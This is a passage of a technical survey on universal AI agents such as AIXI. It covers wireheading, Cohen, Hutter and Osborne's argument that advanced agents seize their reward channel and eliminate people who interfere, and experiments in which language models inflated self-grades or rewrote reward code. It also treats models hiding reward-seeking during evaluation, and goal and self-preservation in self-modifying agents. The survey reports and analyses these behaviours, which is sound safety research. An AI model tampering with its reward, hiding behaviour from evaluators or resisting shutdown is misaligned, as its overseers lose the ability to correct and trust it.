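For this to work, the model must represent the lamp and its image separately. Hibbard's agent learns the difference during a training period, when a separate utility function motivates it to learn a model. If the agent uses the box for a step or two and then switches it off, the lamp reappears in its earlier state. Something other than the percept must have stored that state, so the model needs a separate variable for it.

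In the other example, the agent must match its action to a variable it never sees and has to infer from two others. The three variables follow a fixed sequence, with a 1 percent chance of a disturbance at each step. After 69 steps with the box on, the chance that nothing has disturbed the sequence is one half. Hibbard proves that this agent also leaves the box off.

Both examples involve chance. In a deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model could predict everything without observing it, and Hibbard concedes that such an agent would place no extra value on further observation. It would have no reason to prefer the illusion either. Hibbard also shows that, under certain assumptions, such an agent would not rewrite its utility function to allow delusion.

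The harder requirement is to connect the utility function to the model. The designers write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so they have to describe what matters and rely on the agent to find something in its model that fits. For the lamp, the description is "the environment variable that is observed". For a real machine, it might be the health of John Smith, identified by his name, address and some photographs. Hibbard acknowledges that a description may match nothing in the model, or more than one thing, and that the method can't work if the designers know nothing about the environment. He expects it to work for machines in the physical world, but he supports this with examples rather than a general proof.

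In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responds to the worry that the method needs an accurate model by saying that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot themselves. This is true, but even an accurate model could cause trouble. It would contain both John Smith and the camera's images of him, and a description based on photographs might fit the images better than it fits him. An agent that cared about the images would have a reason to falsify them.

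### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would take control of the reward instead of working out what the rewarded results have in common. Their argument challenges the idea that designers can avoid describing what they want by rewarding results they like. Cohen explains it in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

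Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always a correct measure of how good the world is. The box removes the problem of defining a good outcome. A camera points at it, a program reads the number in the camera's image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with either of two hypotheses:

- **Distal:** the reward is the number on the box.
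- **Proximal:** the reward is the number that the camera sees.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the number on the box and the number the camera records have always been the same, so no amount of past data can separate the two hypotheses. The agent can test them with a simple experiment. Suppose it holds a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal one predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which rules out the distal hypothesis, the one the designers wanted it to believe. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera records.

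Ring and Orseau had assumed that their agents would come to believe that a delusion box exists. This argument explains how an agent could form that belief. Any physical channel for reward can serve as a delusion box, and an agent can discover this by testing the channel.

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen lists in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In slightly simplified form, they are:

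1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about how an unknown environment works.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on them.
3. It is unlikely to have a large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little according to both of them.
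5. If we cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent would run the experiment and aim to control the camera. The last two imply that it would succeed even if people tried to stop it.

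For an agent like AIXI, the built-in bias in the third assumption is a difference in program length. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.7 per step, controlling the camera would yield 1, and the test loses 0.5 if the distal hypothesis is true. With 1,000 steps left, discovering that the proximal hypothesis is true gains 300. The test is therefore worthwhile if the proximal hypothesis has more than 1/600 of the distal one's weight, so its program can be up to nine bits longer. With ten steps left, the gain is 3 and the limit is two bits. With one step left, the test isn't worthwhile even if the hypotheses are equally likely.

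Designers might try to teach the agent that the paper does not count by holding up false numbers during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis then needs only a small addition: the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such measures might make the proximal hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether that is feasible.

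### From a sheet of paper to a catastrophe

An agent that covers a camera with paper to get reward has a reason to stop people from taking the paper away. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the camera, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove it.

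Cohen expects such an agent to keep adding protection, because more energy and materials can always make the reward slightly safer. It might build defences against a comet to raise the probability of uninterrupted reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and under the sixth assumption they would lose the competition for it.

Cohen's interviewers asked why the agent would not just alter its own memory to show the maximum reward. He answered that people would notice and switch the agent off, so it would still have to secure the computer against them. An agent too weak to do that would do better to behave well, so by this argument weak systems should rarely tamper openly. This makes the theory hard to test, because good behaviour from current systems doesn't show whether more capable agents would tamper.

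According to Cohen, the argument does not apply to several kinds of agent. An agent that has only seen chessboards would probably favour "reward comes from winning" over a hypothesis that has to describe the Earth, a computer and the memory cell that records wins. That would violate the third assumption. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards may lose too much reward by running the experiment, which would violate the fourth. The comet is also irrelevant to an agent with a horizon of 20 steps.

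Cohen has also designed agents that violate other assumptions. One is so pessimistic about untried actions that it avoids the experiment, contrary to the second assumption. Another works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about rewards it receives before the operator leaves. If the room is secure, there is a theoretical argument against it taking over the world, so the fifth assumption does not apply. But Cohen doubts that developers will adopt such designs by accident. Even his deliberately optimistic estimate gives only a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by people who aren't trying to avoid the assumptions will violate at least one of them.

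The fifth assumption seems the weakest. Having no argument that something is impossible is poor evidence that it is possible, especially for a task as complicated as defeating everyone who might interfere with a camera. If the first four assumptions held but the fifth did not, the agent would want to control its reward but might be unable to keep control.

### Does training with reward produce an agent that wants reward?

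AIXI tries to maximise reward by definition. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a neural network trained with reward need not do so. Common training methods use reward to adjust the network so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely to happen again. For example, if a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen the robot's tendency to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot later learns how the button works, it may have no motive to press it, because training strengthened its decisions about rubbish, not about reward. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could train the robot to press the button and ignore rubbish.

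Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that trained systems will resemble AIXI. People are a possible counterexample, since evolution selected them for leaving descendants, yet most do not make that their main goal.

This objection contradicts the first assumption, at least as Cohen applies it to reward. An agent that is not trying to get reward does not need good hypotheses about where reward comes from. Cohen would instead describe Turner's rubbish-collecting robot as completely convinced of the distal hypothesis. On that description, the robot violates the third assumption, because it never seriously considers the proximal hypothesis.

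Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays an endless series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, and then do more of that. Cohen considers this the same as deliberately maximising reward. An agent that has learned this strategy would also try it elsewhere and find that it works there.

Cohen also rejects the comparison with evolution. Evolution works slowly and only with real lives, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arise. He says that people do more than pursue pleasure because many human desires are innate, so people are not pure reinforcement learners.

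The video games show that a capable agent must sometimes treat an observed number as evidence about its goal, but not that it would value the number above everything else. A person can work hard for a high score without wanting to break into the machine and change it. Cohen needs the further claim that training favours agents that pursue reward everywhere over agents that pursue it only when a task requires it. If the two kinds of agent behave identically in training, the rewards cannot distinguish between them, just as the agent's past data could not separate the box from the camera.

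Turner's argument also has a gap. It is less persuasive for large language models than for a robot that learns about rubbish long before it learns about reward. Language models learn about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, from text before anyone trains them with reward, so thoughts about reward can be present when that training begins, and the training can strengthen them. Turner has since acknowledged this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it to result from ordinary training.

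### Evidence from trained language models

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simple kind of falsified reward. They first prove that if an agent can always falsify its reward to get the maximum of 1, and honest work gives at most r in expectation, then falsifying is better by at least 1 − r, however the agent discounts the future. This is Ring and Orseau's result for the reward-seeking agent, in the case where the agent has no doubt that the box exists.

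They then trained two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to do arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarise news articles. Each model graded its own answers. In one version of the experiment this grade was the model's reward, and in another an external measure set the reward. On summaries, the self-rewarding models' grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The excess was still about 0.55 with external reward, so overconfidence that did not depend on controlling the reward accounted for much of the inflation. The inflation was much smaller for film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. In arithmetic, one model kept an accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades.

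The experiment confirms that models will learn through training to falsify reward if an easy way to do so is available. It does not settle whether the models wanted reward. Turner's account predicts the same outcome, because high grades led to high reward and training therefore strengthened the habit of giving them. The models also did not need to form hypotheses about the source of reward or interfere with any equipment.

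*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests models on small grid games, including one with a kind of delusion box. In that game, the player earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and one square makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini received an average reward of 13.26, but its score for actual watering was 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures, so it apparently did not benefit from the illusion.

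The prompts did not explain the aim of the game, so a model could have stepped on the square without intending to falsify anything. GPT-5-mini also stayed far below the maximum reward of about 55, which suggests it was not exploiting the square systematically. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reward, and found that this training widened the gap between the models' reward and their performance by the designers' real standard. But those experiments used other games, in which the models exploited badly chosen rewards without altering their percepts.

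The evidence closest to tampering with the reward mechanism itself is from 2024, when Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some models then rewrote their own reward function in a new task without being trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 1 percent of cases, and that further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it. The review rates the overall evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible" because the rates were low and the conditions artificial. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) adds that the actual training did not use the files the models altered.

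Denison's experiment shows that models that learn to exploit tasks can go on to tamper with their reward mechanism. The low rate of tampering fits Turner's view better than the idea that reward was the models' main goal. It provides little evidence about Cohen's argument, which concerns agents that plan far ahead and could defeat any attempt to stop them. A more direct test would repeatedly offer a model a choice between completing a task without reward and receiving reward without completing the task. That test could also mislead, because Africa and Ting point out that frontier models are increasingly able to tell when someone is evaluating them, and a model that wanted reward might hide it during the test.

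## How far the score depends on the reference machine (2015 to 2026)

Whether an agent like AIXI tests its camera depends on how long the programs for the distal and proximal hypotheses are, and the reference machine determines those lengths. The machine also determines how much each environment counts in Υ.

Legg and Hutter considered this problem in 2007. They were partly reassured by the invariance theorem, which implies that changing the machine changes each environment's weight by at most a constant factor. They acknowledged that the ranking of two agents could still reverse, but expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference, at least for highly intelligent agents.

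A constant factor can decide which agent ranks higher. Suppose only two worlds matter, and agents A and B earn the following:

| Agent | Value in world 1 | Value in world 2 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/32 | Score with weights 1/32 and 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.038 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.044 | 0.081 |

Changing each weight by a factor of 4, or two bits of program length, has reversed the ranking. Agent A leads only when world 1 has more than five sixths of the weight of world 2. A translator between two machines may take 10,000 bits, in which case the factor can be as large as 2^10,000. If an agent scores 0.9 on one machine, the theorem then guarantees only that it scores at least 0.9 · 2^(−10,000) on the other, which is practically zero.

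Prediction can recover from such a change of reference machine because data accumulate. A 10,000-bit translator adds at most about 6,930 to Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error, so the predictions still converge. Υ has no similar correction, because it weights the environments before the agent has seen anything. AIXI does receive data, but only about the actions it takes.

### Two bad priors

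Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem by constructing universal priors that make AIXI behave badly.

The indifference prior makes all of an agent's actions equally good. For an agent that has two actions, left and right, and lives for m steps, the prior comes from modifying an ordinary universal machine so that every program must begin with a key of m bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the new machine swaps left and right before passing the action to the rest of the program. The machine is still universal, since a key of all zeros changes nothing. All keys have the same length and therefore the same weight, so the probability of a swap at each step is one half, whatever the earlier bits were. The probabilities of the percepts therefore don't depend on the actions, so every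 policy has the same value and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The effect also depends on the agent's lifespan. If the agent lives longer than m steps, its later actions matter again.

The dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to almost any policy. Choose a policy that a program can compute, such as "always go left". Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The new mixture is

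ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is a legitimate universal mixture.

With ε at 0.1, ν has ten times the weight of ξ. Experience cannot change this ratio unless the agent disobeys, because otherwise both predict the same percepts. In the two-world example, AIXI tried going right whenever it had more than two steps remaining. Under the dogmatic prior, disobeying is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) per step, or about 0.09, while going left is worth 0.5, so AIXI always goes left, however long it lives.

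AIXI abandons the policy only if the reward it expects from obeying falls to about ε or less, since it then has little to lose. It can therefore perform very poorly. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows the policy and earns a third of the available reward, while random guessing would earn half. When choosing among slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something on average.

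The construction works against any Bayesian agent if its designers can reweight the hypotheses freely and the hypotheses include environments with lasting punishments. It does not work for ergodic Markov decision processes if the agent's horizon grows without limit, because the agent can then recover from any mistake and no punishment is permanent.

### What the priors do to scores and optimality

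An AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. The lowest-scoring agent plans like AIXI but minimises reward. Its score is slightly above zero because some environments reward every agent. A finite table of that agent's first actions scores almost as badly. The table is computable, so it can serve as the policy in a dogmatic prior. With ε small enough, AIXI then follows the table for as many steps as one likes.

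Changing the reference machine used for scoring has the same effect. If an ordinary AIXI's first action is left, the scoring machine can give 99.9 percent of the weight to the heaven-and-hell environment in which going left first leads to hell. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", there is a reference machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

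These proofs use machines designed to produce bad results. They do not show that two people who each chose a sensible programming language would disagree about which agents are intelligent. But the definition of Υ allows machines like these.

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. If a rival did at least as well as policy π in every environment and better in at least one, the two would have to act differently after some history. Consider an environment that replays the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would take and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if π is not, because it needs only a finite record and one action. π beats the rival in it, which contradicts the assumption. Pareto optimality is therefore no reason to prefer AIXI to any other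 policy, whichever reference machine one uses.

Balanced Pareto optimality excludes some policies, but it is equivalent to having the highest Υ, so it depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that no known optimality result for AIXI is both substantial and objective, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This was a considerable retreat for Hutter, whose 2005 book had presented these properties as reasons to regard AIXI as optimal.

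*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a prior that disables AIXItl, which follows only programs that it can prove never overestimate their own reward. The prior uses a reference machine that gives the same outputs as an ordinary one, but first spends some time at each step searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output an estimate of 2, above the maximum possible reward of 1. Proving that a program never overestimates therefore requires proving that the search never succeeds. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it is free of contradictions if it is consistent. AIXItl therefore cannot approve any program and has no basis for choosing an action.

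### Stopping too soon

A bad prior can do lasting damage because AIXI may not collect the evidence that would correct it. But no prior can make AIXI explore enough in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau first proved a result of this kind in 2010, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*.

The proof starts from an environment in which "left" always gives 0.5, while "right" begins a detour without reward that lasts about as long as the agent's horizon. By taking a detour, the agent gives up nearly all the reward it cares about. If it kept taking detours, its predictions would converge to the truth and it would realise this. So after some step t₀ it goes left forever. Now take another environment that is identical up to t₀, but in which going right afterwards gives 1 at every step. The agent receives the same percepts in both, so it still goes left and earns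 0.5 per step forever, when it could earn 1.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent's prior makes another detour look like a bad bet, so skipping it isn't an error by the agent's own standards. To learn to act optimally in every computable environment, an agent has to keep exploring forever, for a whole horizon each time.

One solution is to add exploration to AIXI. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) explores whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero. If its horizon grows more slowly than its age, its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must sometimes explore even when it assigns a high probability to the action being extremely harmful or dangerous.

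### What Thompson sampling recovers

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, analysed a method that William Thompson had proposed in 1933 for much simpler problems. Their agent works as follows:

1. Draw one environment at random, with a probability equal to its current weight.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one full horizon.
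3. Update the weights and return to step 1.

Suppose the program for world B, where going right gives a reward of 1, is ten bits longer than the program for world A. An AIXI agent with a horizon of 20 steps never goes right. Thompson sampling picks world B about once in 1,025 draws, and going left never lowers that chance, so it eventually goes right and finds out which world it is in.

A false dogma fails in the same way. With ε at 0.1, Thompson sampling picks the hypothesis without the threat about once in eleven draws. If that hypothesis's best policy departs from the dogma, the agent departs too. When no punishment follows, the agent rules out the threat for good.

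Leike and colleagues proved that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment in its class if each has a positive prior weight. The theorem allows serious mistakes to recur forever if they become less and less likely. It also gives no rate of learning, and the reference machine can cause very long delays. If world B's program were 30 bits longer instead of 10, the agent would need about a billion draws, on average, before it first went right.

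They also bounded the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Regret per step goes to zero if the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. But with discounting by γ^i, the horizon never grows, so recovery would have to get faster and faster over time.

If an agent can't recover from its mistakes, the guarantee about shortfall means much less than it seems to. An agent that walks into a trap where every action gives 0 is acting optimally from then on, since nothing better is available. Worse, Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with this guarantee has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain a large reward. The guarantee also covers the distant future, which matters little to an agent that discounts future rewards.

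Exploration can also be wasteful when the prior is good. Suppose an agent has 100 pulls on 101 slot machines. Machine 1 always pays 0.99. One of the other hundred pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, with each equally likely to be the one that pays. The best plan under this prior is to stay with machine 1, which earns only 1 less in total than always pulling the machine that pays 1. Thompson sampling never pulls machine 1, because it is not the best machine under any hypothesis. It needs about 50 pulls to find the machine that pays 1, so it earns about 50 less.

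In the LessWrong discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, one participant used a similar point to question forced exploration altogether. The participant argued that an agent with a good prior will explore as much as it should without being forced, while an agent with a bad prior may believe in environments that a learning period cannot rule out and that cause disaster later. The second point works against a learning period that ends, but an agent using Thompson sampling never stops exploring, so it will eventually test such beliefs, though it may not survive the test. The first point is harder to answer, because anyone who trusts the prior should prefer AIXI's choices. The case for extra exploration therefore depends on how much one distrusts the reference machine.

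Hutter's class of hypotheses contains the universal mixture itself, so designers can give the mixture nearly all of the prior weight. Thompson sampling then acts like AIXI most of the time and has almost the highest possible Υ, while keeping its long-run guarantee. That Υ still depends on the reference machine used for scoring.

### Proposals for choosing a machine

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the reference machine's state-symbol complexity, which depends on how many internal states and tape symbols it has. A small limit would exclude machines with long strings or elaborate policies built in, but not necessarily those with a dogma as simple as "always go left". Many small machines would also remain, and Legg and Hutter offered no proof that these would rank agents similarly. The AIQ test provides only weak evidence that they would, because all the languages tested were closely related.

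Another idea is to start from an ordinary machine and accept only machines with short translators to and from it. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine. Their figures suggest another weakness. For the indifference prior, the translator that runs the ordinary machine on the machine with that prior takes m bits for an agent that lives m steps. A life of a million steps needs a million bits, so the rule would exclude the machine. For the dogmatic prior, the same translator takes only log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 10 bits if ε is 1/1,024. The translator in the other direction must describe the policy and ε, but a simple policy adds very little. The rule would therefore exclude complicated dogmas but allow simple ones.

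Hibbard's work on the no-free-lunch theorem also showed that Υ is biased unless one restricts the choice of reference machine. For example, a machine can reserve the one-bit program "1" for chess and begin every other program with 0. Chess then has half of the total weight, and Deep Blue becomes one of the most intelligent agents. Requiring every program to have at least L bits would prevent this, because no environment could then have a weight above 2^(−L). But this requirement is not enough in general, because the machine behind the indifference prior has no short programs and still gives bad rankings.

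In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find natural machines without choosing a starting point. He proposed moving at random from one universal machine to another, with shorter translators making a move more likely, and weighting each machine by its long-run share of the time. Machines that many others can easily imitate would get the most weight, and no one would have to pick the weights by hand. Müller found that no stable set of shares exists. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful.

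Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow negative rewards, or punishments, and propose that a good reference machine should give an environment the same complexity when the sign of every reward is reversed. They show that such machines exist. On these machines, an agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0, because its total reward in each environment is cancelled by its total in the equally weighted environment with the signs reversed. The AIQ test had achieved much the same with a random bit that reversed the signs.

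This symmetry condition gives the scale a natural zero and excludes any machine on which "do nothing" scores close to 1, but the ranking of agents can still depend on the machine. Suppose agents A and B, from the start of this section, do just as well in each world's twin as in the world itself. If each world splits its weight equally with its twin, the scores are the same as before, and swapping the weights of the two worlds still reverses the ranking. The indifference prior can also meet the condition. Scrambling the actions does not change the rewards, so if the ordinary machine is symmetric, the scrambled one is too, and every policy scores 0 on it.

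*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that a weak and a strong version of the symmetry condition are equivalent, and presents this as some evidence that the condition is desirable in itself. The equivalence makes the condition more elegant but gives no reason to prefer one symmetric machine to another.

A more practical hope is that large amounts of data would make the choice of machine irrelevant. Genewein and colleagues argue that a fair comparison between AIXI and a trained language model would first give AIXI the same training data. They propose this for fairness, not as a way to choose a machine, but it would also make the choice matter somewhat less. If two machines differ by 10,000 bits on which of two hypotheses is simpler, data that favour one hypothesis by far more than that will make it the more probable one on both machines. A large collection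 of text could easily contain that much evidence about language, physics or human behaviour.

Data cannot settle disagreements between hypotheses that predict the same data. The dogmatic prior depends on such a disagreement, because its threat concerns what happens if this particular agent ever departs from the policy, and no amount of reading can rule that out. Conditioning on data also changes what the score measures. After enough evidence about the actual world, nearly all of the remaining weight belongs to environments that resemble it, so the score barely reflects how the agent would do in very different ones.

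Genewein and colleagues also mention limiting the tasks to those of current or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, so they suggest a softer version in which human interest affects the probability of each task. Either version would make the score depend less on the reference machine, because people would directly influence which tasks count. But Legg and Hutter had turned to universal computation to avoid defining intelligence by the standards of one culture or species.

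## Agents that can rewrite their own policy or goals (2003 to 2026)

AIXI applies the same rule for choosing actions all its life, whichever reference machine it uses. A real program is stored in memory that it may be able to edit, so it could change how it chooses actions or even what it aims for. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that can change any of its own software, provided it first proves that the change is worthwhile. Researchers working in Hutter's framework later asked what agents would do if they could change their own software without a proof.

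### The Gödel machine

As Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *Gödel Machines*, such a machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. This is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The search generates possible rewrites of the code, and looks for a proof that

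expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is

When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof search.

If the axioms prove nothing false, this rule keeps the machine from accepting a small improvement when it would do better to wait for a larger one. Suppose one rewrite would add 5 to expected utility but rule out another that the search would find later. The later rewrite would add 8, and the delay would subtract 1. Leaving the code as it is means continuing the search, so it is worth 7. The machine cannot prove that 5 is more than 7, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem generalises this example: any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for the alternatives that its search would produce. The guarantee is relative to the axioms and the search method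 that the machine starts with.

Hutter's AIXItl also relies on proofs, but it finds them by checking every string of a given length. The Gödel machine tests programs that write proofs, and gives each program time in proportion to its prior probability. This helps because a short program can write a long proof. A program with a probability of 1/1,000 that needs 1,000 steps will finish after at most about two million steps of searching.

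A Gödel machine could start out as AIXItl and improve on it. Suppose pressing a lever gives the maximum reward every time, and the axioms make this easy to prove. The machine could then prove that it should abandon AIXItl's enormous set-up phase and press the lever.

The Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements have no proof. Schmidhuber does not find this worrying, because people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. But programmers constantly improve software by testing it, without proving anything. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau calls the machine a very nice design but raises two further objections. The first is that Schmidhuber had not formalised it enough to show whether and how it works. The second is the time its search would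 take. Ordinary program search takes exponential time, but it can test each candidate by running it. The Gödel machine must also search for a proof for each candidate, which Orseau very roughly estimated would make the time double-exponential. For a problem of size 10, this is the difference between 2^10, or about a thousand, and 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits.

A Gödel machine may also rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the change is better according to the old one. This protects the original goal, but not necessarily anything else. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof search, if the best way to get reward is to repeat one action as fast as possible.

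### Can a machine prove that its successor is safe?

Suppose a Gödel machine considers replacing itself with a faster version that also acts only on proofs, using the same axioms T. The natural argument for the replacement is that the new version will do only what T proves to be good, and that whatever T proves is true. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows why the machine cannot prove the second claim. If whatever T proves is true, then T never proves the false statement 0 = 1, so T is consistent. But Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The logician Martin Löb proved more generally that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can prove anyway. Fallenstein and Soares therefore call the problem the Löbian obstacle, a name they take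 from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

Adding the missing step as an axiom makes T inconsistent, and the agent can then justify terrible decisions. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, at any time. It can press the button now or do nothing and face the same choice again. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it eventually. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

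With the standard axioms of set theory, the agent cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. The obstacle that prevents harmless rewrites also prevents this "procrastination paradox", so a good solution must remove the obstacle without bringing back the paradox.

One partial solution uses a sequence of axiom systems. T₀ is ordinary set theory, T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that begins with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and has to stop. Fallenstein found another sequence in which the agent moves up instead of down, so the number of rewrites has no limit. Each system in this sequence proves that whatever the next one proves is true, but only for certain statements, such as "the AI does not destroy the world", that a computer could check for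 any given period. Fallenstein and Soares show that this works for agents that maximise a computable discounted sum of utilities. They still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

Gödel machines have an additional difficulty because they must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving their code alone. A machine that leaves its code alone keeps using axioms that it cannot prove consistent. It cannot rule out that these axioms are inconsistent and that its later self might find a faulty proof that happens to recommend the best possible policy. It therefore cannot prove that rewriting now is strictly better. The lever example seems to avoid this problem because any delay there loses reward that no later policy can recover. Schmidhuber's theorem still holds because it covers only rewrites that the machine does prove useful, but there may be very few of them.

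### The argument for goal preservation

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goal, whether or not its designers required proofs. A goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's later selves also pursue it. Suppose an agent that wants to plant trees could change itself to want to collect stamps instead. It would then plant fewer trees, which is bad by its current goal, so it keeps that goal. It would also try to stop other agents from corrupting the goal. Hibbard describes Omohundro's paper as closely reasoned but non-mathematical.

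The argument assumes that the agent foresees how the change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. Either assumption could be false for a given agent, and researchers can use formal models of self-modification to work out what would happen then.

### Code that the environment can read and write

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let agents modelled on AIXI change their own code, which the environment could read but not alter. They tested this setup with an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the offer as an extremely high reward for an agent that makes itself unable to do anything except some default action.

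A utility maximiser accepts if it is sure that the offer is real. Suppose an agent with 100 steps left expects to earn 0.6 per step if it refuses and 1 per step if it accepts, for totals of 60 and 100. If a false offer would leave the simpleton with nothing, the agent should accept only if it is at least 60 percent sure that the offer is real. A mistake is permanent, since the simpleton cannot change itself back.

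Ring and Orseau studied agents with a delusion box, which lets an agent falsify its percepts, and also allowed the environment to change the agent's code. At each step the agent outputs an action, a program for the box and the code it proposes to run next. The environment returns a percept and the code that will actually run next, which an infinitely fast computer outside the environment executes. The agent can therefore die, meaning that other code replaces it.

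Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In the special case they analyse, the only programs that can ever run are the reward-seeking agent and a simpleton that always takes the same action. The simpleton sets the box to show a reward of 0, while the reward-seeking agent sets it to show 1. The reward-seeking agent's reward is therefore 1 exactly when its original code is running, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. If both agents already know their environment, they act identically.

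Ring and Orseau suggest that the equivalence holds more generally, under "reasonable circumstances", but the restriction to two programs matters. If a third program also set the box to show 1, the reward-seeking agent would lose nothing by being replaced with it, while the survival agent's utility would fall to 0. Without the restriction, a reward-seeking agent has a reason to make sure that some program keeps its reward at 1, but that program need not be its own.

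Ring and Orseau found the other agents harder to predict. A goal-seeking agent might first look for safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box to fake success, or it might pursue its real goal, depending on which is more dangerous. They expected the knowledge-seeking agent to keep behaving as designed, though more timidly. Even the survival agent does not always learn what it needs to know to survive. If an environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, the agent will eventually stop trying that action and never find out if it later becomes safe.

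### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard gave a short proof that an ideal agent does not rewrite its goal. In Hibbard's model, a program π maps each history to the next action and the program that will choose the action after that. The ideal program π* picks the pair with the highest expected discounted utility, calculated from the agent's present utility function.

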